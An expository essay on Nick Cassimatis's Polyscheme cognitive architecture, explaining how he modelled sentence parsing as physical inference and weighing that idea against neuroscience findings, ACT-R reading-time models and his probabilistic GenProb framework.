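# Nick Cassimatis's work on natural language understanding as inference in Polyscheme

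## Polyscheme and the idea of one set of mechanisms for all thinking

Nick Cassimatis is a cognitive scientist who built computer models of human thought. From the early 2000s he argued that people understand sentences with the same mental mechanisms they use to follow a rolling ball or work out what someone else wants. To support this argument, he wrote programs that ran on Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture (a software framework that represents the fixed organisation of a mind). He introduced it in *Polyscheme*, his 2002 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He developed it at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington and then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), and later turned to commercial language software with the company SkyPhrase.

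Cassimatis opposed linguistic modularity, the thesis that the mind processes language with mechanisms it uses for nothing else. The dispute is sharpest over parsing, which is working out a sentence's grammatical structure from its words. In "The dog bit John", "the" goes with "dog", and together they are the subject of "bit". Linguists have found rules of sentence structure that recur across languages and seem to resemble nothing outside grammar, such as the limits on which noun a word like "herself" can refer back to. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to learn such rules and so must be born with them. In *Grammatical Processing Using the Mechanisms of Physical Inference* (2004), Cassimatis thought there was already considerable evidence for shared mechanisms, but he conceded that modularity would stay plausible until someone explained the formal rules of syntax with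 general mechanisms. He therefore needed a general reasoner before he could explain grammar.

### How Polyscheme works

The reasoner in the thesis worked from a two-dimensional view of a simple physical world. It kept track of which object was which, inferred events that were out of sight, and revised its conclusions when new information came in. Cassimatis tested it on scenarios that psychologists show to infants and young children.

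Even a world that simple calls for several methods of reasoning, and each has a weakness. Searching through possible solutions works on almost any problem but slows down steeply as the problem grows. Stored scripts of typical events give quick answers but fail when the situation differs slightly from the script. Programs that react directly to their sensors keep up with a changing world but cannot plan far ahead. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Attention Manipulations on Operator Performance in C2 Task*, a later technical report in which Cassimatis set out the full architecture, starts from these trade-offs. He wanted to combine the methods but was dissatisfied with the two usual ways of doing so. If a designer translates everything into one formalism, the system inherits that formalism's limits. If each method runs in a sealed module that only sends messages, no method can affect another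 partway through its work.

Polyscheme has modules, which Cassimatis called specialists. Each has its own data structures, such as a graph of constraints for the order of events, a hierarchy of categories, or a neural network that recognises objects. Each specialist computes in its own format and translates into and out of a common formal language only to exchange results with the others. A proposition in this language names a relation, the things it relates, a time interval and a world. For example, Location(ball, shelf, t1, R) means that the ball is on the shelf during t1 in the real world, R. Other world labels stand for hypothetical histories. A specialist can mark a proposition true, false or unknown. Identity propositions, written Same(x, y), are important for grammar and mean that two names refer to the same object or event.

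At every time step all the specialists work on a single proposition, the focus of attention. A component called the focus manager selects it, in the simplest version from a queue, and one pass runs like this:

1. The focus manager takes the next proposition from the queue.
2. Every specialist returns the truth value it holds for that proposition.
3. Every specialist receives the others' values, stores them and draws what inferences it can.
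4. Every specialist may add propositions to the queue, delete some or reorder them.

Cassimatis gave a small example in which a rule specialist holds the rule "if A then B", a perception specialist detects A and C, and a neural network classifies B together with C as a situation D. The perception specialist puts A and C on the queue. When A becomes the focus, the perception specialist returns "true", and the rule specialist infers B and queues it. When B becomes the focus, the rule specialist returns "true" and the network stores the result. When C becomes the focus, the network has both B and C, so it queues D. The other specialists receive D only when it becomes the focus. Cassimatis admitted that this was a cumbersome way to make what looks like a two-step inference. But it keeps each specialist from building on an assumption that another already has grounds to reject, and it makes a proposition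 requested by one specialist available to any other that can use it.

Two principles explain how such different methods can share a focus. According to the common function principle, many algorithms in artificial intelligence reduce to sequences of a few basic operations, called common functions. According to the multiple implementation principle, many different methods can perform each operation.

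| Common function | What it does | In a neural network that recognises objects | In another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward inference | Derives what follows from a set of beliefs | Activation spreads from an object's features to its category | A rule system matches conditions against known facts and adds the conclusions |
| Subgoaling | Finds propositions that would help settle the one in question | The network returns the features on its input side | A theorem prover works back from a conclusion to its premises |
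| Simulating alternate worlds | Draws inferences about a state of affairs that may not be real | The inputs take on features that the object does not have | A search program assumes the truth of an undecided proposition |
| Identity matching | Finds objects that might be identical to a given one | The network lists objects it earlier put in the same category | A case-based reasoner retrieves the most similar stored case |

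Polyscheme can carry out backtracking search, which tries an assumption and undoes it when it fails, as a series of attention fixations, Cassimatis's term for acts of focusing on a proposition. Suppose a ball has rolled behind one of two screens, and the left screen has a window in which a ball behind it would show. No specialist has a value for "the ball is behind the left screen", so a search specialist queues that proposition in a hypothetical world, w1, where it holds. Forward inference in w1 yields "the ball shows in the window", which becomes the next focus. The perception specialist returns "false", so input from the camera enters the search midway. The contradiction closes w1, and the search specialist queues the opposite assumption in a second world, w2. There forward inference places the ball behind the right screen, and nothing conflicts. With more unknowns, the same procedure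 would repeat inside w2. Stochastic simulation estimates probabilities with the same operations but visits the likelier world more often.

Once every algorithm is a series of fixations, a system can interleave two of them. Cassimatis described a local search that reverses the truth value of one proposition at a time until all constraints hold. When the situation resembles a past case, a specialist that remembers such cases can reverse several values at once, and the search then repairs whatever does not fit. He also described a mobile robot running Polyscheme that had to follow a second robot. The second robot went behind an obstacle, and an identical-looking robot came out. Polyscheme inferred that the two were the same robot, then reversed that conclusion when the camera detected a barrier behind the obstacle that would have blocked the way. A standard logical solver could not have done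 this because, with the physical constraints written out for it, it ran out of memory on typical desktop computers at grids of around five by five by five cells.

The common function principle is looser than it sounds, because "forward inference" covers quite different work in Cassimatis's reformulations. In local search, it picks the proposition whose reversal would satisfy the most constraints. In Gibbs sampling, a form of stochastic simulation, it draws a random value from a probability distribution. In backtracking search, it fills in the consequences of an assumption. The algorithms share a format for exchanging results, which is enough for them to cooperate, but this does not show that they are one kind of computation.

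### The cognitive substrate hypothesis

In 2006, Cassimatis, by then at RPI, widened his claim from how a mind combines its methods to how many abilities it needs. He wanted to solve what he called the profusion problem. Even a program that answers questions about football schedules may need knowledge of holidays, baseball, the user's family and the sky, because the user may ask for the first Pittsburgh Steelers game after Thanksgiving, the World Series, a daughter's birthday or the next full moon. A system may also need many methods. To hold a spoken conversation, it might use statistical sequence models to recognise words, search to parse them, and logic or probability to guess the speaker's intention, although each of these tasks constrains the others.

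Cassimatis proposed the cognitive substrate hypothesis, which holds that once a machine has a relatively small set of reasoning abilities at human level, the rest of intelligence is the comparatively easy job of adapting them to new domains. His provisional list covered time, space, parts and wholes, categories, causation, uncertainty, belief and desire. He did not think reasoning about these was easy. In the 1970s Roger Schank had proposed a modest set of primitives for the meanings of sentences, and Cassimatis thought that programme stalled because nobody had solved the reasoning about cause and space that the primitives depended on.

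Cassimatis offered several kinds of evidence, beginning with evolution. Evolution is too slow to have given people mechanisms specifically for thinking about airplanes, parliaments or equity markets, so they must use mechanisms that arose earlier, presumably for dealing with physical objects and with each other. This is hard to dispute for parliaments, but the argument is weaker for language, which he also considered a recent development, because every human society has speech and its age is uncertain. Even if language did arise late, each child might develop dedicated circuits for it while learning it.

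A second line of evidence came from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who represents the meanings of many verbs with a primitive called GO. "John entered the room" becomes GO applied to John and a path that ends in the room. With a different subscript on GO, the same structure represents John becoming drunk, a class extending to 9 pm, or $100 passing to John. So a vocabulary for motion also serves for changes of state, time and possession. This is good evidence about how people organise meanings but not much evidence about parsing, since a mind could describe money in terms of motion and still have separate machinery for syntax.

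Cassimatis also cited experiments by the psychologist Daniel Richardson and colleagues in which people consistently associated the verb "push" with a picture of figures side by side and "respect" with one of figures placed vertically, as if respecting someone meant looking up at them. In a follow-up, people had to work harder to understand sentences with verbs like "respect" while they viewed a horizontal arrangement. He also cited brain studies in which visual and motor regions became active during thought that involved no perception. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) note that some of the early effects in the wider literature turned out to depend strongly on the task or context and that others have failed to replicate.

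His own exhibit was the 2004 parser, which used only the mechanisms of the physical reasoner.

### Shared tissue or shared computation

"The same mechanisms" can mean the same brain tissue, so that the circuits that predict the path of a falling cup also parse sentences. It can also mean the same kind of computation, even if it happens in different parts of the brain. Neuroscientists have since tested the claim about tissue fairly directly, especially in Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT.

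Her group uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to locate the language areas separately in each volunteer. The volunteer reads sentences and strings of pronounceable nonwords, and the group defines that person's language network as the patches of the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond most strongly to the sentences. The position of these patches varies from person to person, so averaging over many brains would blur them with neighbouring areas.

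Kean, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*, applied this method to language and physical reasoning, the two abilities that Cassimatis had joined. Forty volunteers watched videos of unstable block towers and judged either on which side more blocks would land or, in a task matched for difficulty, whether the tower held more blue or more yellow blocks. The language areas responded more strongly to sentences than to nonwords, by 0.99 on the study's scale, but only 0.11 more strongly to the physical judgement than to the colour judgement, and both tower tasks left their activity close to its resting level. The physical-reasoning areas responded 0.89 more strongly to the physical judgement than to the colour judgement, and slightly less to sentences than to nonwords. Twenty-one of the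 volunteers also did a task about other people's beliefs, and the areas for that task also barely overlapped with the physical-reasoning areas.

Block towers cover only a small part of physics, and the study did not test the tracking of hidden objects, the central task of Cassimatis's reasoner. Its language findings cover only the core language areas. The physical-reasoning areas also responded to a demanding test of spatial memory, and *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects and spatial working memory* (2026) reports a similar result, with stronger responses in people who did better on the memory test. These findings are compatible with a partial substrate that serves several kinds of reasoning, though language seems to lie outside it.

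Work on logic supports the same conclusion. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, found that the language areas responded no more to harder syllogisms than to easier ones, and responded only slightly when people worked out the rule behind lists of numbers. They also tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Both had trouble telling who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, which is in the normal range, and both scored well above the average for their age on a test of visual patterns.

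A defender of Cassimatis could reply that the patients' brain damage may have destroyed their stored words and grammatical rules but spared the general reasoner that used to apply them. Grammar would then fail and logic survive, even if one mechanism had served both. The scans are harder to explain this way, because healthy readers have all their grammar, yet their physical-reasoning areas still do not respond preferentially to sentences.

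All of this evidence concerns which brain tissue language uses, and separate circuits may still run similar computations over different stored knowledge. *Similarity of Computations Across Domains Does Not Imply Shared Implementation*, by Fedorenko and Shain, names retrieval from memory, prediction and the building of structure as operations that language has in common with other domains. Similar computations are enough for the substrate hypothesis as a plan for building machines, since a programmer can run one algorithm in two places. The evidence weakens it more as a theory of people, because Cassimatis had cited active visual and motor regions in its favour and his evolutionary argument was about old machinery taking on new work. Kean and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was reasonable to expect language, as a recent cultural invention, to have co-opted older machinery, but reported that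 the search for such overlap had found no support.

The evidence supports his position better on meaning than on grammar. Casto and colleagues propose that the language network parses a sentence and extracts a shallow meaning, and that for deeper understanding the brain must export this result to areas that model minds, objects and places. Fedorenko said in an interview that the McGovern Institute (2025) quoted that the network is "basically a glorified parser" and that the thinking happens outside it. The evidence for this is clearest for minds and thinner for objects and places. An area near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes responds when people read about someone's beliefs, even if nobody asks them a question, and it also responds to silent films that call for the same kind of inference.

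That division of labour still differs considerably from Polyscheme, where any specialist with relevant knowledge can intervene at every step of a parse. The language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog, which suggests that world knowledge does not constrain the structures they build. But in behavioural experiments, world knowledge and the visible surroundings do affect how people process sentences, so information probably also flows back into the language network. Casto and colleagues leave open whether the network sends its output to one suitable area or broadcasts it to all of them, each of which then determines whether to process it further. Broadcasting would be much like Polyscheme's focus of attention, but no single method of recording from the human brain can yet distinguish it from sending the output to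 one area.

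## Parsing sentences as if they were physical events

In 2004, at the Naval Research Laboratory, Cassimatis applied his physical reasoner to sentences instead of rolling balls. He treated the utterance of each word as an event with a time and a category, and a sentence as a larger event with the words as its parts. To parse a sentence, the reasoner had to infer events it had not perceived and determine whether they were the same as events it had perceived. It already did this when reasoning about hidden objects.

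He matched the main notions of grammar with notions that people use to follow physical events.

| Grammar | Physical counterpart | Example in a sentence | Example in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Order in time | "John bit the dog" differs from "The dog bit John" | Loading a gun before pulling the trigger differs from loading it afterwards |
| Constituency (which words form a phrase) | Parts and wholes | "The" and "dog" are parts of "the dog" | Small events combine into larger ones |
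| Word and phrase categories | Categories of events | A common noun is a kind of noun | Running is a kind of motion |
| Attachment | Identity of events | What "with the telescope" belongs to in "John saw the man with the telescope" | Whether the push that knocked something off a shelf was a cat walking past |
| Coreference | Identity of objects | What "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat through the park where it lives" | Whether an object that comes into view is the one that went out of sight |
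| Traces (unspoken phrases) | Object permanence | The missing subject of "eats" in "The man John said eats steak was wearing a hat" | A ball rolls behind a screen and stays there, so something hidden must have stopped it |
| Links between distant words | Long paths | "The man" and "eats" in the same sentence | Whether the red Toyota leaving a car park is the one that entered an hour ago |

Some of the correspondences are closer than others. Words occur in time, so word order is literally temporal order, but the match between traces and hidden objects is an analogy. Some theories of grammar posit traces to explain why "The men John said eats steak was wearing a hat" is wrong. The verb "eats" needs a singular subject, even though that subject is several words away. Linguists disagree about whether traces exist, whereas the obstacle behind the screen exists even when no one sees it.

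Cassimatis wrote rules of grammar in the same form as rules of physics. Under one of his physical rules, if an object is at a place and the space below it is empty, a motion event follows from the first place to the second. Under his rule for transitive verbs, if such a verb occurs, a noun phrase occurs after it. He stored this grammatical knowledge in specialists that Polyscheme already had, none of which needed a new kind of representation. The hierarchy of word types went into the category specialist, word order into the temporal specialist, phrases into the specialist for parts and wholes, and the rules of phrase structure into the specialist for physical constraints.

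### From words to a parse

Cassimatis's main example was "The dog John bought bit him". Polyscheme receives it as a list of propositions that begins with Category(w1, TheUtterance), Occurs(w1, t1), Category(w2, DogUtterance), Occurs(w2, t2) and Meets(t1, t2). Meets(t1, t2) means that t1 ends exactly when t2 begins. From the category hierarchy, Polyscheme infers that w2 is a noun. A noun like "dog" implies a determiner (a word such as "the" or "a") before it, so Polyscheme posits an event called dogDeterminer without yet knowing which event that is. It then resolves the uncertainty by concluding Same(w1, dogDeterminer), which means that the determiner is the "the" at the start of the sentence.

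Verbs work the same way: each implies a subject, and these two verbs also imply an object. The parse consists of the identities Polyscheme finds between implied and spoken events. In the table, NP1 is the whole noun phrase "the dog John bought".

| Implied event | Spoken event | Identity proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner of "dog" | "the" | Same(w1, dogDeterminer) |
| Subject of "bought" | "John" | Same(john, bought-subject) |
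| Object of "bought" (the trace) | "the dog John bought" | Same(NP1, bought-object) |
| Subject of "bit" | "the dog John bought" | Same(NP1, bit-subject) |

"Him" fills the remaining role, the object of "bit". The identities link each word to the words it depends on, which is much the same information as in the tree a linguist would draw for this sentence.

The third identity causes a problem that Cassimatis did not discuss. NP1 covers the first four words, so it includes "bought" and, presumably, that verb's missing object. Read literally, Same(NP1, bought-object) makes an event a part of itself, which no physical event can be. NP1 also begins before "bought", although the rule for transitive verbs places the object after the verb. Equating the missing object with "the dog" alone would keep the event from containing itself. But the ordering rule would still need an exception for relative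 clauses, and it is hard to see what use a physical reasoner would have for one.

### Part inhibition and the word "herself"

Word order and phrases were the easier part of the argument. Among the constraints that look peculiar to language, Cassimatis took on the c-command condition on binding. A phrase X c-commands a phrase Y if three things hold:

- the smallest larger phrase that contains X also contains Y;
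- X and Y are different phrases;
- neither of them contains the other.

The condition requires a word like "herself" to have an antecedent (the phrase it refers back to) that c-commands it. Since c-command is defined entirely by what contains what, Cassimatis could restate it using only PartOf and Same.

His example was "The doctor Mary met at Bill's house likes herself". The smallest phrase containing "the doctor Mary met at Bill's house" is the whole sentence, which also contains "herself", so this phrase c-commands "herself" and can be its antecedent. The smallest phrase containing "Mary" is the relative clause "Mary met at Bill's house", which does not contain "herself". "Herself" therefore cannot refer to Mary, although "Mary" is closer to it than "the doctor" is.

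To explain why people obey the condition, and not just restate it, Cassimatis turned to the fact that the parts of an object move together with the whole, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls the cohesion principle. Someone who tracks a whole object therefore knows roughly where its parts are, and tracking one object with seven parts is much less than seven times as hard as tracking one simple object. Attending to wholes is therefore efficient, and Polyscheme does so through part inhibition. Whenever it identifies entities as parts of a larger one, it inhibits each part, making that part less likely to receive attention.

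By the time Polyscheme reaches "herself", it has inferred that "house" is part of "Bill's house", and that "Bill's house" and "Mary" are both part of the long phrase about the doctor. It inhibits all three, which leaves the doctor as the most likely antecedent. If this worked in general, a rule for watching objects would also enforce a rule of grammar. That would weaken Chomsky's argument for innate knowledge of grammar, since children could learn part inhibition from years of watching objects, or be born with it for that purpose, and then apply it to language.

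Cassimatis demonstrated the rule only on this sentence. The tests that follow are not his, and they show that the rule does not work as he worded it. The phrase about the doctor is part of a larger entity, the sentence. His own parse of "The dog John bought bit him" includes the proposition that NP1 is part of the sentence. Part inhibition should therefore suppress the correct antecedent along with the wrong ones.

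Making inhibition stronger for more deeply embedded parts would correctly favor the doctor over Mary in the original example, but would wrongly do the same in "The doctor believes Mary likes herself", where "herself" has to be Mary. Mary is inside the embedded clause "Mary likes herself" and the doctor is outside it, so the rule would inhibit Mary more.

A better repair is to inhibit only noun phrases inside other noun phrases, which is how Cassimatis applied the rule in practice. This inhibits neither the doctor nor Mary in "The doctor believes Mary likes herself". That is reasonable for a rule about c-command, because both phrases c-command "herself" and linguists choose between them using a separate condition, that the antecedent be in the same clause. But the repair weakens the link with physics, because the cohesion principle gives no reason to treat one kind of whole differently from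 another. It also fails on "The doctor who said Mary hurt herself likes herself". Mary is inhibited in this sentence because she is inside a larger noun phrase. She cannot be the antecedent of the second "herself", but she is the antecedent of the first.

The difficulty arises because c-command is a relation between two phrases, while inhibition is a property of one. Kush, Lidz and Phillips (2015) explain in *Relation-sensitive retrieval* that a plus or minus mark on a phrase cannot represent c-command because it doesn't specify the other phrase in the relation.

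Experiments by Kush and colleagues also count against a general tendency to suppress embedded phrases. In "The photographers that the cyclist posed for still had pictures of him", "him" can easily refer to the cyclist, even though "the cyclist" is inside a larger noun phrase. When they tracked readers' eyes, readers got through a pronoun faster if its gender matched an earlier phrase like "the cyclist", even though that phrase did not c-command it. A phrase like "no cyclist" in the same position did not give this early advantage. People are thus selective about which embedded phrases they ignore. In Cassimatis's own sentence about the dog, the man it bit may well be John, and part inhibition would make that reading harder to find.

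Kush and colleagues propose a mechanism for phrases like "no cyclist" that resembles part inhibition but differs in timing. Such a phrase starts with a mark that makes it accessible, and the parser deletes the mark when it leaves the stretch of the sentence that the phrase c-commands. Such a mark could handle the sentence with two "herselfs", since Mary would be available for the first and unavailable for the second. But the parser has to know the syntactic structure to delete the mark at the right moment, so the mechanism offers less support for the idea that physical reasoning explains the constraint.

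### A full grammar in the same terms

The 2004 correspondences covered broad notions such as order and parthood, but did not show that a detailed theory of grammar would fit the scheme. Cassimatis took up this question at RPI with Arthi Murugesan. In *A Model of Syntactic Parsing Based on Domain-General Cognitive Mechanisms* (2006), they chose Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar (HPSG), which describes words and phrases as bundles of features and combines them with a few general rules. The entry for "dog", for instance, records that it is a singular, countable noun and needs a determiner in front of it.

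Features translate easily into Polyscheme's propositions. The utterance of "dog" is an event, and its part of speech and number are attributes of that event, each with one value. HPSG also uses tags to show that two features share a single value, and Murugesan and Cassimatis wrote these as Same propositions. They then translated four features that govern how phrases combine. In each case, one word or phrase is the head, which determines what kind of phrase results.

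| HPSG feature | Role in a sentence | Recast as | Example outside language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifier | Must come before the head: "the" before "dog", "dogs" before "barked" | Preceding event | Taking out the keys before opening a locked door |
| Complement | Must come after the head: "the food" after "devoured" | Following event | Paying the bill after dining in a restaurant |
| Modifier | Adds to the head without being required: "in the park" in "The dog in the park barked" | Modifying event | Any event that alters another that did not need it |
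| Gap | Stands for a phrase spoken earlier: the object of "uses" in "The table that Jim uses is old" | Super-goal | Launching a ball, as the purpose of swinging a golf club |

The phrase "the dog" shows how the parser works. "The" ends as "dog" begins, and the entry for "dog" includes a preceding event that must be a determiner. Under a tentative rule, the word just heard is the required event, so Same(the, required determiner) becomes likely. The difference specialist, which looks for contradictions between two things that might be identical, compares their attributes. Both are determiners and neither needs anything before or after it, so the parser keeps the identity. A second, firmer rule then combines the words into a phrase that no longer needs a preceding event. The new phrase takes its other main features from its head, "dog", so it counts as a noun phrase.

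With "the go", Polyscheme again uses the tentative rule to assume an identity, this time between "the" and the noun phrase that "go" requires as its subject. The difference specialist detects that one is a determiner and the other a noun, and marks the identity false. The second rule then cannot apply, so no phrase forms. Polyscheme handled the two identical-looking robots the same way: it assumed they were the same robot and withdrew that assumption when something conflicted with it.

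This is the most convincing part of the model, because checking whether two things could be identical is useful far outside grammar. The recast features are weaker evidence, because opening a locked door depends physically on having the keys, while English speakers put "the" before "dog" by convention. Some languages put the determiner last. Murugesan and Cassimatis noted that their treatment of complements was specific to languages with subject-verb-object order, though they expected it to extend to others. The "super-goal" analogy is looser still, since the table is not Jim's purpose in using it.

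Renaming the relation from "super-goal" to "gap" also wouldn't change the rule specialist's conclusions, because the specialist only matches patterns of symbols. Murugesan and Cassimatis even kept HPSG's label, COMPS, in the conclusion of their rule for complements. To show that goals and gaps involve the same reasoning, they would have needed a planner that used these rules to pursue goals as well as to parse.

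### How much the two parsers establish

Cassimatis and Murugesan wrote the word entries and grammar rules by hand. Their claim is therefore about the machinery that draws inferences from grammatical knowledge, and doesn't explain the source of that knowledge. Murugesan and Cassimatis suggested that children might learn language quickly because much of the machinery is in place before they start to talk. That is possible, but neither parser learned anything, and a child still has to learn that "dog" needs a determiner and "go" needs a subject.

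Murugesan and Cassimatis concluded that general mechanisms are sufficient for parsing. This is true of their examples, but it is a modest result, because the rule specialist is a general system for applying if-then rules and programmers can write a parser in almost any such system. Cassimatis also made the more ambitious claim that general mechanisms explain why grammars have the constraints they do, and he predicted that every universal constraint on syntax would turn out to have a general cognitive mechanism behind it. Part inhibition was his only worked case, and he wrote that both its influence and the wider model still needed empirical confirmation. The 2006 parser did not test the prediction, because it encoded its constraints as rules.

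Neither paper reports how many sentences the parser handled correctly or compares its behaviour with that of people. Murugesan and Cassimatis did not aim for close fits to human data because, they argued, a narrow model of one component, such as the retrieval of past tenses, has so few constraints that its designer can easily fit it to one data set without learning much about the mind. In a model of the whole parsing process, the parts have to work together, which limits the designer's freedom. This is a sensible argument for building broad models, but they did not measure their parser's breadth. A count of the constructions or sentences it covered would have served their purpose better than a fit to reading times.

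### Parsers tested against reading times

Other researchers were building parsers in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture by the psychologist John Anderson that combines a memory for facts with if-then rules that act on the facts retrieved. Vasishth and Lewis used such a parser to simulate behavioural data in *Modeling sentence processing in ACT-R*, the same year as Cassimatis's first model. Lewis and Vasishth (2005) presented a fuller version in *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval*. Their parser, too, was small and hand-built, but it predicted the reading time of each word.

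The predictions come from ACT-R's general theory of memory. To attach a verb, the parser has to retrieve an earlier phrase, and the retrieval time T, in seconds, depends on that phrase's activation A:

A = ln(Σ t^−0.5) + Σ W × (1.5 − ln n)

T = 0.14 × e^(−A)

In the first sum, t is the time since each earlier use of the phrase, so activation fades unless the phrase is used again. The second sum runs over the cues that match the phrase, such as its category. W is the weight of a cue, and n is the number of items in memory that share it. If the parser last used a phrase one second ago, and a single cue with a weight of 1 matches only that phrase, retrieval takes about 31 milliseconds. If the cue also matches a second phrase, the time doubles to about 62 milliseconds.

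Lewis and Vasishth traced how their parser processed "The lawyer that the editor hired admired the writer", which has nearly the same structure as Cassimatis's sentence about the dog. Attaching "hired" took 240 milliseconds, compared with 178 for "admired", because at "hired" the parser also has to retrieve the phrase that fills the verb's missing object. Polyscheme makes the corresponding inference when it equates NP1 with the object of "bought", but Cassimatis did not use this to predict processing time. Polyscheme works in discrete steps, so he could have tried comparing the number of steps at each word with reading times.

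Human readers do slow down at such verbs. In an experiment by Daniel Grodner and Edward Gibson, people read "sent" 67 milliseconds more slowly in "The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor hoped for a story" than in a version where the reporter did the sending. The model predicted a slowdown of 105 milliseconds there, and one of 27 milliseconds at the main verb, "hoped", where readers showed essentially none. Across five experiments, R², a measure of how much of the variation in reading times a model captures, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. Lewis and Vasishth kept every setting the same throughout and estimated only one, the factor of 0.14, from the data. This largely addresses Murugesan and Cassimatis's worry about overfitting.

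Later ACT-R parsers also relied less on knowledge entered by hand. Dotlačil and de Haan (2021), in *Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory*, collected parsing steps from a large set of sentences that people had annotated with their structure. The model stores these steps as memories. At each point, it retrieves the three most active memories and takes the most common action among them. They tested the model on four garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong structure before a later word corrects them. Activation at the correcting word was lower than in a clear version of the same sentence, as expected, although the difference was negligible in one pair.

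Dotlačil and de Haan also compared the model with the reading times of 181 people who had read a corpus of stories. Its predictions explained some variation beyond what word length, word frequency and position could account for, but the effect was modest, and the researchers gave the model the correct structure again at every word. In *Parsing as a Cue-Based Retrieval Model*, Dotlačil (2021) also tested a parser of the same kind on two controlled reading experiments, one of which used eye tracking, and obtained good fits.

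These results support a weaker thesis than Cassimatis's. Lewis and Vasishth regarded language comprehension as a specialised process that has its own representations but is subject to general limits on memory. They treated the question of whether it shares mechanisms with other cognitive processes as separate. Dotlačil and de Haan come closer to Cassimatis's view, since their model retrieves grammatical knowledge in the same way as any other fact.

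The ACT-R parsers made little use of knowledge about the world, and Polyscheme had the most to offer there. Murugesan and Cassimatis pointed out that people take the telescope to be the instrument in "I saw a star with a telescope", but usually take the astronomer to have it in "I saw an astronomer with a telescope". Grammar allows both readings of each sentence, so a parser needs information about stars and astronomers to choose between them. They considered this a strong reason to parse inside a general reasoner, but their 2006 parser handled only syntax, and they left the choice between readings to later work.

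## Combining grammar with world knowledge in one probabilistic framework

In 2008, Cassimatis extended his argument from syntax to all language use. He, Murugesan and Magdalena Bugajska wrote *A Cognitive Substrate for Natural Language Understanding* for AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. They argued that researchers must state every problem in language, from morphology (the structure of words) to pragmatics (what speakers mean in context), in terms of one set of reasoning and representation abilities. They proposed such a set, described systems based on it, and wrote that their results with real-world systems suggested a significant advance.

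Murugesan and Cassimatis had already given ambiguity as a reason to parse inside a general reasoner. The number of possible structures grows quickly as a sentence gets longer. "I saw the man on the hill in the park with a telescope" has 14, depending on what each of the three prepositional phrases modifies, and two more such phrases raise the total to 132. A parser that works alone must choose one of these without using world knowledge or pass them all to another program. If grammar and world knowledge are expressed in the same language, a fact about telescopes can rule out a structure before the parser finishes building it.

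### Grammars with no last phrase

In 2009, Murugesan and Cassimatis, in *Parsing PCFG within a General Probabilistic Inference Framework*, worked out how to do this for a simpler kind of grammar than the HPSG of their earlier parser. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rules for expanding phrases, each with a probability. One of their examples is:

X → (0.75) a | (0.25) Y Z

A phrase of type X becomes the word "a" with probability 0.75, or a phrase of type Y followed by a phrase of type Z with probability 0.25. The probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of all the rules it uses.

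Researchers have also used PCFGs to model RNA folding, recognise activities in video and infer people's plans. Murugesan and Cassimatis connected this range of uses with the cognitive substrate, since the relations in a PCFG are order, category and parthood. But RNA folds without cognition, so the range may reflect how general the mathematics is rather than how minds work.

A PCFG cannot represent causes, the meaning of a sentence or what the listener can see. More general methods, such as Bayesian networks (graphs of variables that influence each other's probabilities), can represent these things, but they usually need a complete list of objects before they start. No such list exists for a grammar in which a noun phrase can contain a clause that contains another noun phrase. Murugesan and Cassimatis gave a similar example from outside language. If every mammal has a mother who is a mammal,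 and no mammal is its own ancestor, then one mammal implies infinitely many.

Even a finite list of a rule's instances can be too long to store. *Memory-Efficient Inference in Relational Domains* explains that the memory needed to write out every instance grows exponentially with the number of things the rule relates. In a world of 1,000 objects, a rule about three things has a billion (1,000³) instances. The paper's solution was LazySAT, a solver that exploits the fact that most possible statements about a domain are false and most instances of a rule hold trivially. LazySAT cut memory use by orders of magnitude, but Murugesan and Cassimatis pointed out that methods of this type still require all the objects to be declared in advance.

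The problem is smaller for a sentence that the listener has already heard. A ten-word sentence has only 55 stretches of consecutive words, and specialised PCFG parsers record which types of phrase each could be. Endless derivations then arise only if the grammar has silent phrases or lets a phrase expand into another that covers the same words. World knowledge gives a stronger reason to allow unlisted objects. Someone who hears "The burglar came in through the window" infers that there is a building, and probably an owner, though the sentence mentions neither.

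### GenProb and the unseen plane

Murugesan and Cassimatis's solution was GenProb, a language with two kinds of rule. A causal conditional gives the possible effects of a cause, with probabilities that add up to 1. A logical conditional has no probability and allows no exceptions.

Murugesan and Cassimatis introduced the language with the example of a radar station. Any particular plane has a 1% chance of being in range. A plane in range causes a strong blip with a probability of 0.3, a weak blip with 0.5 and no blip with 0.2. Noise can also cause weak blips, but only planes cause strong ones. These are causal conditionals. The example also includes the logical conditional that if a plane's collision warning goes off, an alarm sounds at the station.

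Two features of causal conditionals make it possible to reason about planes that nobody has listed:

- Under mandatory causation, an effect cannot occur unless at least one of its possible causes does. Logical conditionals carry no such requirement.
- A rule can mark some of its variables as posited, which permits the system to create a new object to fill them. In the radar rule, the plane is a posited variable.

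A strong blip must have a cause, and only a plane can cause one. Because the plane is a posited variable, the system creates a plane to explain the blip. A weak blip could come from a plane or from noise. Under the formulas, the probability that a plane is in range and causes a weak blip is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, compared with 0.001 for noise, so a plane is about five times as likely.

The 2004 parser made the same kind of inference when it processed the word "dog" and posited a determiner. GenProb adds a way to compare such an inference with the alternatives, which the earlier parser's truth values (true, false and unknown) did not provide.

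### How the search can stop

Murugesan and Cassimatis draw conclusions from a GenProb theory by converting it into a weighted satisfiability problem. In an ordinary satisfiability problem, a program searches for truth values that make every statement in a set true. In the weighted version, some statements may be false, but each false statement adds a penalty, and the program searches for the truth values with the lowest total penalty. If each penalty is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, adding penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the solution with the lowest total is also the most probable.

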